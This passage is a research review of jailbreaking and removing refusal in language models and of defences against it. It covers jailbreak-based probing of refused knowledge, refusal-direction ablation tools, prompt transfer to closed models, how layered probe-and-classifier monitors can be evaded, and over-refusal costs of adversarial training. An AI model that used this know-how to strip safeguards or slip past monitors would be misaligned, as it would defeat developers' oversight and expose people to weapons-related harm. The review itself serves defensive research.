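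*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) avoids judging the wording of replies by checking the tool calls themselves. It reports how often a model makes any call and how often the calls it makes are unsafe. Together these give the overall rate:

P(unsafe call) = P(any call) × P(unsafe | any call)

Suppose a model makes tool calls on 40% of harmful prompts and half of those calls are unsafe, so 20% of the prompts lead to unsafe calls. An edit could double that rate by making the model call tools on 80% of prompts, without changing how it distinguishes safe calls from unsafe ones, or by making every call unsafe without changing the number of calls. A fall in refusals is consistent with either change. The 73% completion rate is harder to dismiss, since an agent can't complete tasks just by changing the wording of its replies.

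### Reading answers that a model refuses to give

Probes can also recover information without making the model output it. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied numerical questions that chat models tend to refuse to answer, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They tested two Gemma 2 models and Yi 6B with questions about countries, occupations, political figures and invented names.

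They first jailbroke each model and recorded the number it gave for each country, occupation or person. In a separate run, they gave the model a neutral sentence that mentioned the subject but not the refused question, and stored the last token's activation. A linear probe then learned to predict the jailbroken answer from the neutral activation. Because the answers were numbers instead of yes-or-no labels, the probe used regression:

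w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

Each row of A is an activation, y lists the jailbroken answers, and λ limits the size of the weights. The researchers tested the probes on subjects held back from training.

The correlation between the probe's predictions and the jailbroken answers exceeded 0.8 across models for a country's average IQ. For occupations, Gemma 2 9B reached about 0.7 on most attributes and over 0.9 on some. The two smaller models did considerably worse, though many of their correlations were still around 0.6. Probes for political figures and invented names were generally weaker. Each published correlation comes from the model's best layer, chosen by its score on the test data, so the results look somewhat better than they would on new data.

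A correlation of 0.8 means that the probe accounts for 64% of the variation in the jailbroken answers, but it doesn't measure whether those answers are true. Shrivastava and Holtzman had no correct values to compare them with, and they note that many of the attributes are poorly defined or impossible to measure reliably. The model refused to answer some questions because it couldn't know the answer. An invented name doesn't refer to a particular person, so any personal fact a jailbroken model gives about it is made up.

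The researchers accept that a jailbroken model may be confabulating (inventing an answer to suit the prompt). To examine this, they trained new probes on activations from the jailbreak prompts. Correlations rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case with a jailbreak that used example answers, while the change with a role-play jailbreak ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. The researchers first describe the increases as a possible sign of confabulation, but later call them surprisingly small and conclude that jailbreaks bring out "latent 'beliefs'".

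An increase of 0.1 in the correlation isn't negligible. Going from 0.7 to 0.8, for example, raises the explained share of variation from 49% to 64%. But the test can't show whether the model recalls the number or invents it. In either case, the model is more likely to compute an answer for the jailbreak prompt, which requests the attribute, than for the neutral sentence, which doesn't.

Base models, the versions that existed before safety training, provide better evidence that chat models don't invent their jailbroken answers on the spot. Base models answer the questions without a jailbreak. For many attributes, a probe trained on a base model's activations and answers predicted the chat model's jailbroken answers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model. If the associations existed before chat training, the jailbreak can't have created them from nothing. They could still be false,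 since both versions may have learned the same stereotype from the same text.

Shrivastava and Holtzman also argue that models use the information. They had Gemma 2 9B and the other models compare up to 15,000 pairs per subject type, such as which of two countries has more of some attribute, and turned the choices into a ranking. For two attributes of occupations, the probe's predictions on Gemma 2 9B had a rank correlation above 0.7 with this ranking. But the models usually refused to make the comparisons too, so the researchers had to jailbreak them again. The agreement shows that jailbroken answers are consistent across two kinds of question, but it doesn't show that the information affects ordinary replies. Removing the probe's direction and repeating the comparisons would be a more direct test.

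For an attacker, the practical gain is small. Training the probe requires either jailbroken answers or a base model that answers freely, and someone who has either can get answers by asking the model directly. The method also predicts only numbers, and the study didn't test whether activations reveal something like instructions for a harmful task. Even a probe trained on the base model needs the chat model's activations, so an attacker can't use it on a closed service. The study matters more to developers, because it suggests that safety training can stop a model from stating an association without removing it.

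### How cheap it is to remove refusal

The simplest argument for publishing offensive research on open models is that anyone can already remove their refusals, so another method adds little risk. The history partly supports this. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, so people were making such models, often by further training, more than a year before Arditi and colleagues published their paper.

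The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, but the most popular ones skew that average, as even the tenth most popular had 2.6 million. According to Harabor and colleagues, more than 9,000 models on the site had names advertising the removal of the refusal direction by November 2026.

Removing refusal has become much easier since 2024, partly because of interpretability research. Arditi and colleagues' method works without the examples of harmful replies and gradient-based training that earlier methods needed. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), users had to understand a model's internals to apply the method until November 2025, when other people automated it in a free tool that takes one command. Production then rose from about 89 new uncensored models a month to about 338.

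The tool seems to have added to production in its first month rather than replaced older methods. It accounted for 132 new models, or 55.5% of the total. Other methods produced about 106, slightly more than the previous monthly average. But the tool can't explain the whole increase. It produced 54% of new models in early 2026, so output from other methods must have grown too, perhaps because there were more good open models to modify.

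More uncensored models don't necessarily mean more misuse. 10a Labs also searched for applications built on such models and found 1,643. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, but the growth accelerated in mid-2025, before the tool existed, and coincided with improvements in software for installing and running models at home. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as usable for legitimate or harmful purposes. A language model sorted the underlying repositories, so the totals are approximate.

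People could already remove a model's refusals before Arditi and colleagues' paper, but making removal easier could still have an effect. About 17 months after the paper, a tool made its idea accessible to people without technical knowledge. Withholding the paper might have delayed the tool, but it wouldn't have prevented the older kinds of uncensored model. The timing of the applications suggests that convenient software mattered more than any particular method of removal.

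The argument is strongest for prompt search on an open model. Mechanistic AutoDAN gives someone with the weights almost nothing new, because they can remove refusal once and then ask anything, while a search has to find a new prompt for each request and may fail. Removing directions works less well on some models, as Winninger found with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, but further training is an alternative.

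### The case for and against publication

Collu and colleagues make a version of this argument in their ethics statement. They write that their method makes existing jailbreak techniques more efficient but doesn't introduce a new kind of attack, and that knowing how models represent refusal can help researchers build better safeguards. To limit misuse, they left out operational details they considered unnecessary and withheld the harmful replies their attack produced.

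The statement doesn't mention transfer, even though it is one of the four questions the paper's results address. This is a serious gap, because transfer lets prompt search work against models whose weights are private. Withholding replies does little to prevent this, since the prompt is what transfers. Collu and colleagues also released their code and data, so others can run the search themselves.

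The size of this risk is uncertain, because there is little evidence that probe-guided prompts work on closed commercial models or that probes shorten the search as a whole. An attacker also has little reason to target a closed model unless it is better at the task than an open model that doesn't refuse. If it is better, even a low success rate may be worthwhile, because the attacker loses little from a failed attempt and can still use the open model.

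*The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* gives a more general way to judge such cases. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible and whether attackers would discover the knowledge anyway. The paper argues that AI researchers borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where publishing a software flaw often helps defenders. It warns against assuming the same of AI research.

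The software model of disclosure fits released weights poorly because nobody can patch every copy. According to 10a Labs, other people repackage each original uncensored model 2.4 times on average, so deleting the original leaves the copies in circulation. Publishing a new way to remove refusal doesn't help defenders protect models that are already public, but it can inform decisions about the next release. Arditi and colleagues hoped to make that contribution, and Siu and colleagues give it as the reason to take their results seriously.

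A jailbreak prompt that works on a commercial service resembles an ordinary software flaw. The developer can fix it by retraining the model or filtering the prompt, and may do so before attackers learn of it if researchers report it privately. The analogy is weaker when a paper describes a search method, because the method may still find other prompts after the developer blocks one.

Barez and colleagues call interpretability inherently dual-use. They note that an analysis of how a model refuses could help attackers write requests that avoid triggering a refusal, and that techniques for correcting a model's factual errors can also insert false information. They advise researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety mechanisms when the potential harm justifies it, and to work with developers on fixes before describing the failures of deployed models. But they oppose restricting interpretability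 research as a whole, because openness lets other people check results and find hidden failures.

Collu and colleagues published a reversal test, without which both attackers and defenders might have overestimated the method.

Private disclosure is also limited in Tan and colleagues' scenario, where companies fine-tune a public model and keep the resulting models private. A researcher who finds a transferable prompt can notify the original model's developer, but perhaps neither knows which companies have built on it. Publication is then the only practical way to warn everyone affected. The warning could describe the weakness and its severity without including working prompts.

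The forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* recommends showing risky work to a small group of trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. The main risk it discusses is that interpretability will help developers build more capable AI, though one commenter replied that such concerns are small compared with the benefit of people knowing about the work. If the same rule applied to jailbreaks, the access comparison suggests restricting optimised prompts that work on several closed models but not new methods for editing open weights, where restriction would achieve little. Holding back the prompts could prevent harm until the models' developers respond.

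A comment on *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* goes further and suggests keeping interpretability research off the internet, for example in an encrypted library. The commenter worries that AI systems might read the research and use it to seek power. Such a library would also exclude many of the smaller companies in Tan and colleagues' scenario, which have models to protect but no ties to the research community.

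The post *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* argues that these tools favour defenders when used correctly, though it allows for exceptions. Whether this holds for refusal depends on who can inspect and change the model. The developer of a closed model can inspect its activations directly, while an attacker has to work with a substitute, and the results may not transfer. With open weights, the attacker can inspect the model just as directly as the developer, and can alter a copy that the developer can no longer change.

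## Defences that use the same internal signals

A developer can read the same activations as a white-box attacker, and can do it during every conversation on its service. An attacker's probe predicts the model's own refusal, or the harmfulness that usually leads to it. A developer can instead train a probe to predict whether a conversation breaks a written policy, even when the model would answer. The developer may also run a separate classifier whose weights and training data are secret. A prompt that suppresses refusal still has to pass these checks, whose results the attacker's probe doesn't predict.

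Developers can also use these signals in training to teach a model to refuse even when something has suppressed the activity that normally leads to refusal.

### Scoring a conversation token by token

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules that Anthropic uses to generate training conversations. The system is mainly meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, which are single strategies that work on most questions in a domain.

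Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. Its replacement, the *exchange classifier*, reads the reply in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing. The exchange classifier is a language model and cost about 50% more to run than the previous pair. Linear probes could reduce this cost because they read activations that Claude has already computed.

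At each token t, the probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector ψₜ and computes a score:

zₜ = w·ψₜ + b

A single odd token can produce a high score, so during training the researchers average the scores of the last M = 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one of sixteen tokens scores 8 and the rest score −2, the average is about −1.4 and its sigmoid is below 0.5. In operation, the system instead uses an exponential moving average, which stores only one number between tokens.

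The training labels pose a harder problem. Each label covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to judge a reply before it is finished. Suppose a harmful and a harmless conversation begin with the same words. Ordinary cross-entropy would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply each token's loss by a weight:

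ωₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The sum covers every position in the conversation, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high-scoring positions.

For example, three positions might have averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2. If the conversation is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.17, compared with 2.07 if all positions count equally, so the probe is barely penalised for scoring the opening as harmless. If the conversation is harmless, the weighted loss is 2.10 instead of 0.74, because nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm. This larger penalty reflects how the probe is used, since a single false alarm is enough to block the rest of the reply. Smoothing and weighting each made the probe more robust, and combining them worked best.

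### Probes compared with fine-tuned classifiers

To compare detectors fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. They then tested the detectors on about 7,000 attempts by *red-teamers* (people paid to look for weaknesses) who had not contributed training data.

The probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than a classifier built on a very small language model and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two language-model classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked the attacks less similarly than the two language-model classifiers did, so the probe was probably using different information.

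The probe itself requires very little computation. Applied to 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

The 0.1% threshold doesn't show that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. Chemists and biologists could so face more false alarms than the average user, even if the overall refusal rate is the same. The attacks also came from a fixed collection, so this test doesn't show how the probe performs against people who can adjust their attacks in response to its decisions.

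### The production system and its red-teaming

In the final system, a probe monitors every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Haiku 4.5 also reads the conversation, and the two scores decide the outcome together:

z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, or about one escalated conversation in 110.

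Red-teamers attacked this system and three predecessors for rewards of up to $35,000. The table counts *high-risk vulnerabilities*, which are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused | Vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
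| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two language-model classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest result is the reduction in cost. In the third system, the first classifier read all traffic and accounted for 77% of the cost. Replacing it with a nearly free probe would alone reduce the relative cost from 27.8% to 6.4%. The rest of the saving comes from reducing the share of escalated traffic from about 10% to 5.5%.

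The paper compares the final system's refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in an earlier Anthropic study, but Anthropic's newer implementation of the same design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The probe reduced the computation the defence needed but not its false alarms, since the probe system refused somewhat more traffic than the two systems before it.

Its improvement in robustness is uncertain. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. Anthropic also changed the protected model, four of the eight questions and the reward rules between tests.

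In about 1,700 hours of work, no red-teamer got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. The third system had also passed this test in the reward programme, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Training refusal to survive interference

Unlike a probe, *adversarial training* changes the model, by simulating attacks and teaching the model to refuse anyway. Simulating attacks with GCG takes a lot of compute because each training example needs its own suffix search, so researchers have turned to changing the activations directly.

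In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues first tested whether successful jailbreaks depend on suppressing the refusal direction. They took working prompts from four attack methods and reset the activations' component along this direction to its average for undisguised harmful requests. Most of the attacks then failed. Applying the reset to harmless requests would probably make the model refuse those too, so it isn't a defence on its own.

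Their defence, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction on a random share of harmful training examples and trains the model to refuse anyway. It also trains the model to answer harmless requests helpfully. Because the direction changes as the model learns, ReFAT recalculates it every four steps. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 27% to 13%, and the success rate of attacks that remove the refusal direction fell from 53% to 10%. ReFAT added computation equal to about half a forward pass per training step.

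Yu and colleagues describe removing the direction as close to the worst possible disturbance, but they compared it with only 99 random directions per request. Random directions rarely affect refusal much, so this comparison is weak evidence for the claim.

*Latent adversarial training*, or LAT, searches for a damaging disturbance instead of assuming one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps:

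1. Find the change δ, no longer than a set limit, that maximises log P(harmful reply | h + δ).
2. Update the model's weights to raise log P(refusal | h + δ).

Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs four layers at once, but only at the prompt's tokens. On Llama 3 8B, LAT combined with a related method reduced GCG's success rate from 20% to 1%, though refusal training alone reduced it to 4%. The combination needed nine times as much computation as refusal training. A GCG-based method, tested on Llama 2, needed more than 6,500 times as much.

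Both methods may protect a model only against disturbances like those in training. *DeepRefusal*, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), varies the disturbances during training by removing the refusal direction at random layers and tokens. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) try to build several independent refusal mechanisms. They find a direction that controls refusal, remove it and retrain the model to refuse without it. They then find another, remove both and retrain again, for ten rounds. On the resulting Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to 1%. In a version trained with only the latest direction removed each round, the rate rose to 97%.

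Across five models and six attacks, the average success rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for LAT and 3.3% for DeepRefusal. The difference from LAT could be due to chance, and on Gemma 2 9B one attack succeeded 21.5% of the time even though LAT stopped it completely. The last five directions were almost inactive on harmful prompts, so it is unclear whether all ten represent separate working mechanisms.

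Training on refusals with varied openings may be a simpler way to spread refusal over more dimensions. In a study of a 1-billion-parameter model, Labunets found evidence that this training makes refusal harder to remove.

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) vary the simulated attacks instead. They train many disturbances at an early layer to maximise the *nuclear norm* of a matrix C, whose columns are the average shifts that each disturbance causes at a later layer. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is large when the shifts are strong and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular.

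This variety helped most against an attack that disguises requests as code. On Llama 3 8B, the average harmfulness score was 22 out of 100 without a defence, about 19 with each of four earlier methods and 8 with the new one. A set of 64 varied disturbances worked as well as 512, so variety seems to matter more than quantity.

None of the main comparisons includes a probe-guided search. Several refusal mechanisms should be harder to bypass than one, but an attacker who has the defended model's weights can train a new probe on that model, and the probe may detect a combination of all the mechanisms.

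### The cost in harmless requests refused

In their own papers, ReFAT and LAT appear to cost almost nothing. With ReFAT, Llama 3 8B complied with 97.6% of harmless requests that sound alarming, about the same as before. With LAT, it complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. Later tests by other researchers found much higher costs on the same model:

| Defence on Llama 3 8B | XSTest requests refused (Coalson and Hong) | OR-Bench requests refused (Chen, Wang and colleagues) |
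|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% |
| LAT | 40% | 38% |
| ReFAT | – | 30% |
| DeepRefusal | 30% | 32% |
| Ten-round training | 8% | – |
| Varied disturbances | – | 20% |

XSTest and OR-Bench both consist of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so these figures don't apply to ordinary use. On everyday instructions, the LAT model in Coalson and Hong's test still complied 98% of the time. The increase in refusals also depends on the model. With LAT, OR-Bench refusals rose from 6% to 22% on Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 1% to 5% on Mistral 7B.

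The tests in each later study may also favour its own method. Coalson and Hong trained on 200 XSTest requests and tested on only 50 others, so each reply counts for two percentage points. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained on 1,000 OR-Bench requests other than those in their test. The figures for ReFAT are the least certain because it has no official implementation, and Coalson and Hong left it out after failing to reproduce its results reliably.

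### Detectors on unfamiliar attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on new red-teamers, who worked in the same programme and on the same subject as those who supplied the training data. Probes can perform much worse on data that differ more from their training data. Wang and colleagues found this with unfamiliar datasets, and Kirch and colleagues found it with unfamiliar jailbreak methods.

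Those were simple probes trained on small public datasets. Developers of commercial services have more data and can adapt the probe's design, but they still encounter the problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing designs trained on short inputs failed on long ones. New designs solved this, but probes also needed varied training data to handle multi-turn conversations and deliberate attacks. Google has since deployed probes to detect misuse in Gemini. Like Anthropic's researchers, Kramár and colleagues got the best accuracy for the computation used by pairing a probe with a language model, in their case one given written instructions for classifying text.

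*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) tests generalisation more strictly by training its detector on about 5,500 prompts that include no jailbreaks, so every attack in the evaluation is new to the detector.

Moving a detector to another product is harder still. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that applies a fixed policy to one model. The paper leaves open whether the probe works on other deployed systems. According to the paper, detecting help with biological weapons would probably require new training data and a separate evaluation. Detectors that read activations can also be attacked directly.

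### Single neurons as detectors

Probes need labelled examples, which may not exist when a new kind of misuse appears. In November 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tested whether individual neurons could detect harmful text without any. A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe its contribution to the residual stream as

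a(x)·v,

where v is a fixed vector and a(x) is how strongly the neuron responds to the input. A detector can simply read a(x), once someone has found a suitable neuron.

Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because many respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what neurons respond to and what they add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

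Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons in open-weight models as detectors of harmful text. They chose each neuron based on the passages that activated it most and what it contributed to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

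One neuron from the first paper suggests why. It adds "John" to the output both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is consistent, but a detector based on it would flag Bible questions. A trained probe can offset such a neuron with others that distinguish the two subjects. Neurons may therefore be most useful as temporary detectors while a developer collects labels.

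### What layering and secrecy add

In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers argued on their Transformer Circuits Thread that classifiers may fail in different cases from safety training and system prompts, so developers could use them together. If either of two checks can block a reply, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

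Suppose the probe and the Haiku classifier each miss 10% of attacks. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. Their rankings differ, which is encouraging, but an attacker will look for prompts that both miss, even if such prompts are rare in a fixed test set.

Anthropic's probe and classifier aren't fully separate checks, because the classifier never sees a conversation that the probe doesn't escalate. If the probe misses a share m₁ of attacks and the second stage misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the total is

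m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂.

With m₁ = 1% and m₂ = 5%, the system misses about 6%. This explains why the probe's threshold is low enough to escalate 5.5% of traffic. The model can also refuse separately, so either it or the classifiers can stop a harmful reply.

Secrecy makes a search harder to guide, because an attacker who sees only whether a service blocked a reply can't tell which failed attempts came close. Probes were meant to solve that problem. The attempts also run on the developer's servers, where staff can notice them and close the account. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 69 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. If layering defences reduces the chance to 0.01%, it takes about 6,900 attempts, which gives the developer much more time to respond.

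Secrecy doesn't make a classifier more accurate, and the red-teamers who found the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems had only ordinary access to the protected model. The value of secrecy can also be hard to verify. PGP-Guard, for example, relies on a secret rearrangement of weights, and there is no clear reason why this should work. Cunningham and colleagues warn that bugs in the surrounding software can make even a perfect classifier ineffective, and they recommend regular human testing of the complete system.

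### What restricting access can and cannot do

Keeping weights and activations private rules out attacks that need direct access to them, and stops an attacker from switching off the model's monitors. It can't prevent attacks developed on an open model from transferring to the private one.

Developers can't restrict access to a model once they have released its weights. A user who runs a downloaded model controls the surrounding software and can leave out any probe or separate classifier, so only defences built into the weights come with the model. ReFAT and similar training can make removing a refusal direction less effective, but the user can also train the model further.

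A company that fine-tunes an open model and offers it as a service can train a probe on its own version and keep the labels and thresholds private, although attackers can study the public original. A company that only buys access to another developer's model usually can't see the model's activations. It can add a text classifier, but it has to rely on the developer for probes.

Restricting access to activations also limits who can find problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less reliable as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, outside researchers who see only text will find it harder to check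 a developer's safety claims. Giving selected researchers supervised access to activations would let them test the monitors without giving every customer the same access.
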